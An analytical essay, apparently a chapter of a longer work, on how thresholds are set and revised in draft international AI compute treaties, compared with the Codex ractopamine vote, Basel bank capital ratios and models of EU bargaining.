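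Most people who know how to build these tests work for developers, for evaluators paid by developers, or for security agencies with their own interests. A legislature that chooses a capability threshold will depend on them for the test protocol, even if it sets the pass mark itself. It could reduce this dependence by fixing the protocol before anyone knows how the next models will score, because the parties would then find it harder to tell which choices favour them.

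A rule can also combine the two measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy required new tests when a model's effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last round. If legislators used compute as a first filter, as Newsom's experts suggested, the parties would have to agree on a compute threshold, a pass mark and a test protocol. They could trade a lower compute threshold for a higher pass mark.

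## Draft treaties and voting weighted by computing power

No treaty in force limits how much computing power a country may use to train an AI model, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four contain a compute threshold, while the others focus on verifying compliance and don't specify a number. These thresholds would have a harsher effect than those in EU or California law, because a company that trained a model above the upper one would break the law, however careful its safety work.

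The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10^24 operations. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses 10^25. The highest figure, 10^27, appears in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* and its *Appendixes* (2025). Aguirre wants an international ban because a company can usually escape a local one by moving.

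| Draft | Monitoring or licensing begins | Prohibition begins |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not given | 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Their paper mentions 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an initial ceiling, above which a model gets closer scrutiny, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he presumably knew what the earlier one was meant to propose, but its wording supports only closer scrutiny.

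### Why the bans begin at different points

Scher and colleagues start from the premise that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. A threshold that is too low would deprive the world of useful products, while one that is too high could, in their view, kill everyone. That second harm is a very large L in the rule set out earlier for weighing the two errors, so they want a ban even where the chance of danger is small. In a separate explanation of the numbers, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

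MIRI chose a threshold of 10^24 operations because it was slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, and it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It also allowed for the one to two years it imagined would pass before the agreement took effect, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore match one that takes 9 × 10^24 today.

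The 10^25 threshold in the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues looks more like a focal point. The researchers favour compute partly because it builds on the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. A reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that political feasibility, not safety analysis, had determined the thresholds in existing laws. Someone replying from MIRI's side agreed and added that the team had concentrated on the safety analysis.

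Aguirre's scheme depends less on its compute threshold, because any system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need official approval of a safety plan before training, whatever its compute. The ban at 10^27 sits above these rules, along with a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model. *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, also puts a licensing tier below its ban. A high ceiling is easier to defend when regulators already examine the models beneath it. The 10^27 ceiling was far above the models of early 2025, but if David Sacks's estimate of the frontier is right, it would now stop further growth in compute almost at once.

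Enforcement is another reason to prefer a high threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The estimate comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

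At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^27 in more than three years. Inspectors would therefore have almost no time to catch someone breaking MIRI's limit, compared with plenty for Aguirre's. MIRI acknowledges that ease of monitoring favours higher thresholds but gives this little weight. To address the problem, its draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside declared sites and relies on whistleblowers and intelligence work to find undeclared ones.

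### A ban weakens as algorithms improve

A fixed threshold in domestic law covers more models each year, but a treaty that bans training above a threshold stops developers from crossing it, so the main change is in what they can achieve below it. If efficiency triples every year, negotiators have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually to keep the same capabilities out of reach. By contrast, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected thresholds for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that they would affect only a few frontier systems.

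The timetable for revisions therefore matters. Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, cites a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If training efficiency triples each year, a threshold loosens by about 20% in two months. A single discovery can loosen it further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, though such research is probably harder to police than the training itself.

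### Who could change the number

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would initially have two members, the United States and China. The Council would appoint a Director-General to run a technical body, which would propose changes to the thresholds. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council could act on its own initiative only if both agreed. If they disagreed, the existing thresholds would stay in place. Other countries would have to follow these thresholds but would have no vote, though the Council could invite some of them to its discussions and could later admit new members.

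The Director-General could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so a member that preferred the old threshold could wait for it to lapse. The member might also be able to veto the change sooner, because the draft does not clearly exempt emergency changes from the veto. Article III also does not specify whether the Director-General could renew a change that had lapsed.

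The inspection rules give each country more power to tighten the limit than the voting rule alone does. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If China wanted a threshold of 10^23, its inspectors could refuse every American run above that level, and the United States could respond only by refusing Chinese runs too. Within this range, the effective threshold is the lower of the two countries' preferred thresholds. Neither country can raise the upper limit alone, so the more cautious one has the advantage.

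Aguirre envisages an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate the agreement creating it. The agency would agree limits with the signatories, and those limits would be legally binding in each country. It could lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if that was safe, for example if developers could prove their systems safe. The appendixes set no voting quota and give no country a veto, so it is unclear whether the agency could overrule the United States or China. The limits would stay in force unless there was agreement to lift them.

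Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators act quickly, citing the European Commission's delegated acts as a model. The panel would track how much compute models need to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. If the best models used to need 10^25 operations for that score and a new one needs only 4 × 10^24, the panel could lower the threshold to match. This would leave less to negotiate, but someone would still have to choose the tests, which Al Ramiah and colleagues leave to further research.

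Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The conference in the 2023 treaty could therefore review the number every year and still leave some parties with the old one.

### Tightening only, or moving either way

A campaigner might prefer a body that can lower the threshold but never raise it, since companies could not then lobby for a higher number. But such a body may be slower to lower the threshold, because it could not undo a cut that went too far.

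Suppose a discovery suggests that a threshold of 10^24 is too high and should be 10^23. A country thinks this is equally likely to be true or false, and expects to find out after a year. The treaty lasts ten years. The country counts a loss of 1 for each year the threshold is ten times too low, and a loss of L for each year it is ten times too high.

If the country waits, its expected loss is 0.5 × L, because either kind of body can lower the threshold once the alarm proves true. If it tightens at once and the alarm proves false, a body that can move either way restores the old threshold after one year, so the expected loss is 0.5. A body that can only tighten keeps the lower threshold for ten years, so the expected loss is 5. The country should therefore vote to tighten immediately if L is above 1 when the body can move either way, but only if L is above 10 when it can only tighten.

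The advantage of being able to both raise and lower the threshold depends on the voting rule. If every member has a veto, a member that prefers the lower threshold for other reasons, perhaps because it holds back a rival, can refuse to raise it after a false alarm. In practice, the body can then only tighten the threshold. The 30-day limit in Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this because an emergency cut ends unless the members renew it, but 30 days may be too short to learn whether the alarm was true.

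### Votes in proportion to computing power

A treaty could weight each country's vote by its computing power instead of giving two countries equal vetoes. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in their data set and China around 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries. The table shows who would control decisions if these shares were votes.

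| Share of votes needed | Who can adopt a change | Who can block one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50%, up to 75% | The United States alone | The United States |
| Over 75%, up to 85% | The United States with enough votes from anyone else | The United States |
| Over 85%, up to 90% | The United States and China together | Either of them |
| Over 90% | Both, with some other countries | Either of them, and possibly others |

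At a quota of 80%, the United States needs 5 more percentage points, which it can get from China or from half of the other countries' votes. Similarly, the United States holds about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

An invented example shows how the rule affects the threshold. A treaty has 20 parties and a current threshold of 10^25. The United States wants an exponent of 27, China wants 25.5 and the other 18 countries want 24. As before, each country accepts any exponent at least as close to the one it wants as the current 25.

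| Voting rule | New exponent |
|---|---|
| Weighted by computing power, 75% needed | 27 |
| Weighted by computing power, 80% needed | 25.5 if China proposes, 26 if the United States does |
| One vote each for the United States and China, both with a veto | 25.5 if China proposes, 26 if the United States does |
| One state, one vote, simple majority | 24 |

Raising the quota from 75% to 80% cuts the highest possible threshold by a factor of ten. The 80% rule gives the same result as two equal vetoes only because the other 18 countries oppose any increase. If allies with 5% of the votes also wanted a threshold of 10^27, the United States could set it without China's consent under the weighted rule, but not with equal vetoes.

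These results depend on small differences in shares that are hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share at about 20% in 2019 and 40% at the start of 2022, but leaves open whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data. At a 75% quota, China could have blocked any change with 40% of the votes, but not with 15%. The paper also counts machines by location, and their owners or users may be in another country. If American companies moved machines that make up 5 percentage points of the US share to an ally, the United States would drop to 70% and lose its power to decide alone, although its companies would control as much computing power as before.

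Counting chips by owner wouldn't settle the matter either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. About 17% belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside the Chinese total, and a difference of just 5 percentage points can decide the outcome.

### Keeping powerful countries in the treaty

The main argument for weighting votes by resources is that powerful parties can obstruct rules they reject. This argument is especially strong for a treaty because they can also leave it. Scher and colleagues want decision-making power to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities". They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Countries with few chips may join even without much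 say, because they have worse alternatives than countries with many. Belfield suggests that only countries with certified AI rules should be allowed to import advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues would also deny chips to countries outside the treaty.

But the six-month estimate is an argument for giving the two leading countries equal vetoes rather than votes strictly in proportion to their computing power. With 15% of the votes, China could not block a change at any quota up to 85%, yet it could wreck the agreement by leaving. A country can undermine the treaty once it has enough computing power to train a dangerous model, and a larger share beyond that adds little to its power to do so.

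The main objection to resource weights, that they favour the regulated side, applies here too. At a quota of 75%, the United States could raise the threshold from 10^24 to 10^27 alone, and it is home to most of the companies that a ban would stop. It would have reason to be careful because it would share in any catastrophe, but its companies would gain most from a higher limit. Weights based on current computing power also reward countries for building more data centres, an odd incentive in a treaty meant to restrain AI development. Negotiators could remove this incentive by fixing the weights at a past date, but the votes would then reflect an increasingly outdated balance of power.

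A one-state, one-vote rule gives more influence to countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer if a dangerous model escaped. In the example, these countries get the 10^24 threshold they want, and the United States and China then have to decide whether to obey it. If either leaves, the lower threshold won't protect anyone from that country's models.

A treaty could require two majorities, one of countries and one of computing power, much as the EU's Council counts both governments and population. In the example, with an 80% quota for computing power, no change would pass, because the United States would block 24 and the 18 smaller countries would block anything above 25. Neither side could impose its number, but the threshold would stay where the original negotiators had put it, even as better algorithms made it weaker.

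## Food standards and bank capital: two older numbers

The one-state, one-vote rule has a real counterpart in food safety. The United Nations' food and health agencies founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to set international food standards. In July 2012 it fixed a disputed limit by a margin of two votes out of 136. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree how much capital banks must hold, works by consensus. Both bodies' numbers have been in force long enough to show who followed them and who got around them.

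### A limit proposed by scientists

Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle put on muscle instead of fat. Farmers feed it to the animals until shortly before slaughter, so traces remain in the meat. The United States, Canada and Brazil allowed it, but China did not, and the European Union had banned such growth promoters since 1996. Codex set the limit at 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to UN News (2012).

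These figures came from the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists who advise Codex. According to Lin (2013), in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*, JECFA found the evidence inadequate in 1993. It reviewed the drug again in 2004, when it could use a study of people's heart responses funded by the manufacturer, Eli Lilly. JECFA then set a safe daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight. A 60-kilogram adult could therefore take in 60 micrograms a day, the amount in 6 kilograms of muscle or about 670 grams of kidney with residues at the limit for each.

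JECFA confirmed its figures in 2006. In 2010, after studying new data from China, it confirmed them again and estimated that a diet including organ meat would use up about half of the safe intake. The European Food Safety Authority had criticised JECFA's data and methods in 2009. According to the official report of the 2011 session, extracted by the University of Reading (2011), JECFA's secretary replied that the European agency had reviewed only the published evaluation, not the original data.

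The chair of that session saw three options: adopt the limits, keep waiting or stop work on them. A stricter limit, such as 5 micrograms, was not among them and would probably have satisfied neither side. The exporters needed some lawful residue level more than any particular one. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reports that American law allowed 30 micrograms per kilogram in beef and 50 in pork. The United States was therefore campaigning for a limit three to five times stricter than its own. For the EU and China, even a very low limit would have meant accepting meat from animals given the drug.

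Black's median voter result therefore does little to explain why the limit was 10. The members were choosing between JECFA's figure and no figure, which made JECFA the agenda setter, although it had no vote and no stake in the meat trade.

### Sixty-nine votes to sixty-seven

Codex normally decides by consensus, but its rules allow a simple majority to adopt a standard once members have made every effort to agree. Each country has one vote, and the EU casts one for every member state present. At the 2011 session, China and the EU had 28 votes between them. China pointed out that the two together produced 70% of the world's pork, and argued that a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. The Commission decided by 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, not to vote on the limits that year. Some delegations accepted the limits but thought Codex had not yet tried hard enough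 to reach consensus.

A year later, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) gives the results of the three votes that followed.

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should the ballots be secret? | 92 | 41 |
| Should the Commission vote on the limits now? | 68 | 64 |
| Should it adopt the limits? | 69 | 67 |

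Seven members abstained on the last question, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. The limits passed with 69 of the 136 votes cast, the smallest possible majority. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the limits would have failed, which is presumably why the European Commission complained of "a single vote difference" in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012). If all 27 EU members were present and opposed the limits, they cast 40% of the votes against.

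The ballot was secret, so the blocs are known only from what governments said. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States were among the countries that had argued for the limits. *Ractopamine* (Council of the European Union, 2012) lists China, India, Russia and many African and Asian countries as opponents alongside the EU. The margin was small, and outsiders cannot tell which countries decided the outcome or whether any voted against their stated position.

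### Why a voluntary limit was worth fighting over

Codex standards are voluntary. Before 1995, a government that disliked a proposed standard usually let it pass and said it would not apply it. This changed with the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its agreement on food safety measures. The WTO presumes that a food rule that conforms to the Codex standard complies with the agreement. If another member brings a case against a stricter rule, the government must justify the rule with scientific evidence and a risk assessment. If the government loses, the WTO can authorise the other member to retaliate with tariffs.

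The EU had already been through a similar dispute over growth hormones. Codex adopted limits for several of them in 1995, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then won a WTO case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and the WTO authorised retaliation in 1999. The EU kept the ban despite years of retaliatory tariffs. The two sides eventually settled, with the EU admitting more duty-free beef from cattle raised without hormones (Smythe, 2024, *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle over international food*).

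Both sides knew from this experience that winning on ractopamine might not open every market, because a large importer could lose the vote and then a court case, and still refuse the meat.

### What the losing side did

The EU kept its ban. In October 2012 its farm ministers adopted conclusions, reprinted by 3tres3 (2012), expressing regret that an international standard had been decided by a margin of two votes. An earlier draft, in Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), included a request for ways to suspend work on a standard until members agreed. Some governments also wanted Codex to require a large majority when a vote was unavoidable.

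China kept its ban too. In December 2025, more than 13 years after the vote, the American pork producers' association was still complaining to the US government that China's policy contradicted the Codex limits (NPPC, 2025). The association is an interested party, but no one disputes that the ban exists. China also requires American pork to test negative for the drug, according to Pork Business' *U.S. Pork Industry Speaks Up on Improving Trade Relationship with China*.

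Exporters adapted to the European ban, and none brought a WTO case over it. Canada set up a scheme to certify pork as free of ractopamine, and Smythe found that most hog producers in western Canada had stopped using the drug, although they had supported their government's campaign for the limits. Brazil, which also appears to have voted for the limits, later banned the drug to protect its exports.

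The limit had more influence on Taiwan, a smaller importer. The United States had been questioning Taiwan's ban at the WTO since October 2008 (University of Reading, *WTO News Item, 30 June*, 2011). Taiwan allowed residues in beef within weeks of the Codex vote and in pork from 2021. American pressure had begun long before the vote, so the limit may only have made it easier for Taiwan's government to give way.

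*The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard, 2012) warned that majority voting could undermine the universality of food standards. The evidence since then is mixed. In 2023 Codex voted again, on a similar drug called zilpaterol, and adopted limits by 88 to 49 with 11 abstentions, over objections from the EU, China and Russia. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) shows that a simple majority was still enough, though some European governments had wanted a larger one. A two-thirds rule would have required 92 votes and blocked the limits. But members adopted more than 400 pesticide limits and everything else on the agenda by consensus at the same session.

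In 2023, Britain suggested a footnote that might have let members decline to apply the zilpaterol limits. The United States and many others rejected it, partly because Codex standards are voluntary anyway and partly because a footnote would devalue the standard. An exporting country that expects to cite the limits in a trade dispute has good reason to oppose exceptions.

An AI treaty that adopted a compute threshold by a bare majority of countries would face the same difficulty, but with more danger. The EU and China disregarded the Codex limit by setting stricter rules, and the cost fell mainly on foreign farmers. A country that disregarded a compute threshold would have laxer rules, which could endanger everyone else. Trade pressure would also be less useful. A large pork importer can make exporters change how they farm by refusing to buy, but a country with few chips has little that a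 frontier developer needs.

### Eight per cent in 1988

The Basel Committee could not have outvoted its large members, because it had no votes to count. It agreed its first capital standard in July 1988, when it had members from 12 countries. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The standard required:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

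The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts toward the capital requirement. A loan to a company counted in full, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent. A home mortgage counted at half its value, so $100 of mortgage lending needed $4.

The Committee published no calculation that led to 8%. Its text refers to consultations and preliminary testing, and to the aim of sound and consistent ratios across international banks. The push for an agreement came from the United States, where banks complained that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. American and British regulators published a joint proposal in January 1987. After that, without a wider agreement, Japanese banks in London and New York might have had to meet a standard that Japan had no part in writing.

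Japan accepted the ratio but won a concession on what counted as capital. Japanese banks owned large shareholdings that they had bought cheaply decades earlier, and the accord let banks count 45% of the unrealised gain on such shares. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $4 billion of its owners' money, and shares bought for $2 billion that are now worth $10 billion. It can add 45% of the $8 billion gain, or $3.6 billion, and report a ratio of 7.6%. If the shares lose half their value, the gain shrinks to $3 billion and the ratio falls to about 5.4%, even if every borrower is still paying. Japanese share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, which reduced the banks' capital.

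West Germany wanted a stricter definition of capital, limited to shareholders' equity and published reserves. It got part of this, because at least half of the 8% had to be core capital of roughly that kind. American banks could count certain preferred shares in the core half. All banks had until the end of 1990 to reach an interim ratio of 7.25%, and two more years to reach the full 8%.

The next large change was to the risk weights. From 2004, the Committee's revised rules allowed large banks to estimate the weights with their own models, if their regulator approved. The requirement stayed at 8%, but if a bank's model gave a mortgage a weight of 15% instead of 50%, the capital needed for $100 of lending fell from $4 to $1.20.

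### Seven per cent, by 2019

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee, which by then had members from 27 jurisdictions, concentrated on common equity, the form of capital that absorbs losses most reliably. In September 2010 it agreed on a minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, up from an effective 2%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that falls into the buffer may keep operating but must restrict dividends and bonuses. The minimum for total capital stayed at 8%.

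The United States, Britain and Switzerland broadly wanted higher ratios and an early start. Germany, France and Japan were more worried about the effect on their banks and on lending. The Committee does not publish minutes, so there is no public record of the figures each country first asked for, and nobody can calculate how close 7% was to the middle. When the Committee announced a provisional deal in July, it did note that one country had reserved its position until the numbers and dates were settled. Press reports identified the country as Germany.

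The July deal had already softened the definition of capital that the Committee proposed in December 2009. The draft would have stopped banks counting certain assets that can become worthless in a crisis, such as tax credits that depend on future profits. The final text let banks count three kinds of these assets toward capital, up to a cap. One kind was the rights to service mortgages, which mattered mostly to American banks. The timetable was a further concession to the reluctant countries.

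| From 1 January | Common equity required, including the buffer |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% |
| 2015 | 4.5% |
| 2017 | 5.75% |
| 2019 | 7.0% |

Even so, the new definition was much stricter than the old one. In the Committee's survey of banks' accounts at the end of 2009, the average common equity ratio of the large banks fell from 11.1% to 5.7% once the new deductions and risk weights applied. That drop of 5.4 percentage points is larger than the 4.5% minimum itself, so more was at stake in the definition than in the percentage.

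The same holds for compute thresholds, because the rules for counting operations help decide which models are covered. California's legislators also kept the 10^26 threshold while they made concessions elsewhere. However, delaying the rules would be a bigger concession in AI than in banking. At its recent pace, frontier compute would grow about sixteenfold during a two-year transition, and developers could release several generations of models before any duty took effect.

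Consensus was also easier because Basel's figure is a minimum. Countries that wanted more could set higher requirements at home, and Switzerland soon planned a common equity requirement of 10% for its two largest banks. For these stricter countries, agreeing to 7% meant that foreign competitors would hold at least that much, which was better than no agreement. Consensus on a minimum therefore gives the most power to the least willing member. A federal AI law that let states go further would work similarly, while one that overrode state laws would make the number a maximum as well and give stricter states a reason to oppose it.

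### The banks' estimates and the economists'

Banks took part mainly by supplying evidence. They commented on the drafts, and 263 provided accounts for the Committee's survey. In June 2010 their international association, the Institute of International Finance, estimated that the planned reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015 than without them. A group of central bank economists working with the Committee estimated a loss of about 0.2% for each extra percentage point of capital. The association's estimate covered a wider set of reforms, but that probably does not explain all of the difference.

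Most independent estimates of the best ratio were well above 7%. The Committee's own study of August 2010 found that the benefits of more capital still exceeded the costs at considerably higher levels. In *Optimal Bank Capital* (2011), David Miles, Jing Yang and Gilberto Marcheggiano put the best ratio at around 20% of risk-weighted assets. In a November 2010 letter to the *Financial Times*, 20 finance academics called for equity of at least 15% of total assets, which is stricter still because it uses no risk weights. The agreed 7% was closer to what the banks and the reluctant governments wanted than to what most of these economists recommended. Bank shares rose on the first trading day after the announcement, which suggests that investors had expected a higher ratio or an earlier deadline.

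### Better evidence than AI has

No one can make the same comparison for 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because no one has published an estimate of the best compute threshold that rests on comparable data. JECFA could start from a dose with a measurable effect on the heart, and a laboratory can detect 10 micrograms of ractopamine in a kilogram of pork. The economists had records of banking crises in many countries and could use them to estimate how often crises occur, what they cost and how much capital would have absorbed the losses. There is no such record of frontier AI catastrophes at different amounts of compute.

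Better measurement narrowed the range of numbers without ending either dispute. Opponents of the ractopamine limits also objected to growth drugs because of animal welfare and consumers' wishes, objections that toxicology studies could not resolve. The bank capital estimates depended on how long the damage from a crisis lasts, and economists still disagree about that. AI negotiators have the same kinds of disagreement about values and far less evidence to rule out a bad number.

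The two older numbers also go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. A person's tolerance of ractopamine does not change from year to year, so a limit that was safe in 2012 is still safe unless JECFA made a mistake. Banks learned to hold less capital against the same loans, but this took them years, and the Committee took more than two decades to respond. At the rate of efficiency gains MIRI assumed for its draft treaty, a compute threshold would be badly out of date in less time than the Basel Committee gave banks to reach its first interim ratio.

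## What recorded negotiations and experiments show

A single case, such as the Basel Committee's agreement on 7%, fits several models of voting and bargaining. To find out which model usually predicts best, researchers need many negotiations in which they know what each party wanted and what it got. The best-known collection of this kind covers the European Union. Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König used it in *The European Union Decides* (2006) to test competing models on the same set of laws.

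### 162 disputes on a scale from 0 to 100

The project identified 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals from the years when the EU had 15 members. *Evidence with insight*, the book's closing chapter (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), gives the wording of health warnings on tobacco and the funding of student exchanges as examples. For each issue, the researchers interviewed people who knew the talks well, many of whom had taken part. These experts defined the two ends of the dispute, which became 0 and 100, and placed every government, the Commission and Parliament on the scale, along with the final outcome and, where one existed, the fallback. They also rated how much the issue mattered to each party. A later round brought the total to 125 proposals.

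The model that predicted best was the compromise model. It averages the parties' ideal points, giving each party a weight equal to its power multiplied by the importance it attaches to the issue:

outcome = Σ (position × power × importance) ÷ Σ (power × importance)

Suppose three parties negotiate how much of a cigarette packet a health warning must cover, on a scale where 0 means 10% of the packet and 100 means 50%. The figures are invented.

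| Party | Position | Power | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 0 | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Small state | 100 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Commission | 70 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

The weighted positions add up to 160,000 and the weights to 3,100, so the model predicts an outcome of about 52, or a warning that covers 31% of the packet. The small state has a third of the large state's power but offsets most of that gap by caring more. If the large state cared as much, with an importance of 90, the prediction would fall to about 35.

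Achen showed that this average approximates Nash's bargaining solution when each party's dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from the outcome and failure to agree would give every party the same large loss, D. A party with ideal point xᵢ then gains D − (x − xᵢ)² from an agreement at x. The solution maximises the weighted product of these gains, which is the same as maximising the weighted sum of their logarithms. When D is large, each logarithm is close to ln D − (x − xᵢ)²/D, so the best x is near the weighted mean, which minimises the weighted sum of squared distances.

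The same approximation gives extra weight to a party that would lose less than the others if the talks failed. The compromise model has no term for this. It would therefore understate the influence of France, Germany and Italy in the AI Act talks, since all three could accept having no rules on AI models.

### A winning model with large errors

Schneider and colleagues report that models of pure bargaining did best as a group and that models based on formal procedure, such as who proposes and who can veto, did worst. Mixed models fell in between and did worse the more procedure they included. A model built on threats between parties did only slightly better than the procedural ones.

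Their explanation is that EU governments prefer unanimity even when a qualified majority would be enough. The same governments negotiate with each other for years, and their alliances change from issue to issue, so each expects to need the others later. Spain's reluctance to outvote three large states in 2023 fits this pattern.

However, the best model was not very accurate. In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) calculated its average errors using formal voting power, which depends on how often a party's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. He then searched for power scores that would fit the outcomes better. The table gives the errors in points on the 100-point scale. Under consultation, the governments could ignore Parliament's opinion, while under codecision the governments and Parliament had to agree.

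| Procedure | Issues | Formal voting power | Best scores within experts' estimates | Best scores without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, qualified majority | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Consultation, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Codecision, qualified majority | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Codecision, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

The EU adopted the AI Act by codecision with a qualified majority, the category with the largest forecast error. If exponents from 10^23 to 10^27 operations are placed on a 100-point scale, that error of 27.3 points equals about 1.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 12 in compute. A forecast made in November 2023 with that margin of error could not have distinguished a threshold of 10^25 from one of 10^26.

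Achen also found that the unweighted average of all positions predicted outcomes just as accurately, so formal voting power seems to add nothing to the forecast. Schneider and colleagues accept that simple averages often predict better than models with a stronger theoretical basis, but point out that an average does not explain why the parties ended up in the middle.

The evidence also covers only proposals that led to a decision, leaving out those that the Commission withdrew or the governments did not decide on in time. The data therefore probably make compromise look more common than it is. A similar collection of American AI bills would include SB 53 but not SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

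### Large states, the Commission and Parliament

States with more votes did no better than small ones at getting outcomes close to what they wanted, and in several studies they did worse. In one set of pairwise comparisons that Golub cites, no large state did significantly better than any small one, and Denmark and Finland both did better than France.

His own search for better power scores gave stranger results. He started with 100 sets of scores for the 17 parties, kept the sets with the smallest errors, and repeatedly combined and slightly altered them. For codecision with a qualified majority, the best set gave no power to France, Germany, Italy or Britain, and the most to Sweden, Ireland and Finland. Germany scored as influential under consultation with a qualified majority but powerless under every other procedure.

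Germany's influence is unlikely to have varied so much. More likely, the search fitted chance patterns in the data, since it chose the scores to match the same outcomes it used to measure the errors. In the smallest category, it adjusted 17 scores to fit 12 issues, so the drop in error from 19.2 to 6.1 is weak evidence about power. Golub calls the results for that category tenuous and acknowledges that either the compromise model or the data may have fundamental problems.

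Researchers also disagree about how much influence the Commission and Parliament have. Thomson later estimated that each had at most 30% of the Council's influence, and many of his estimates were between 3% and 15%. Slapin argued in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* that errors in the data had made both look weaker than they were. Errors about individual governments partly cancel out in the Council's position, which is an average of many governments' positions, but any error in the single estimate of Parliament's position remains.

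He tested this with simulated negotiations in which he gave the Council and Parliament equal power. After he added errors with a standard deviation of 8 points to every position, a standard analysis rated the Council as more powerful in 92% of the simulations. When he corrected for such errors in the real data, the estimated influence of Parliament and the Commission roughly doubled, making their combined influence similar to the Council's.

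Parliament also had more influence under codecision than under consultation, according to Slapin. Formal procedure therefore seems to affect at least Parliament's influence, even though the procedural models predicted outcomes poorly.

### Can the data tell the models apart?

Slapin argued more broadly that errors in the data could make a bargaining model predict outcomes better than a procedural model even if the procedural model were correct. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an agenda setter can often move the outcome twice as far from the fallback as the reluctant party's ideal point. Suppose the fallback is 0, the Council wants 30, and Parliament, which makes the proposal, wants 80. The model predicts 60. If an expert mistakenly places the Council at 38, the prediction rises to 76, so an 8-point error in the Council's position causes a 16-point error in the prediction. The average of the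 two positions rises only from 55 to 59.

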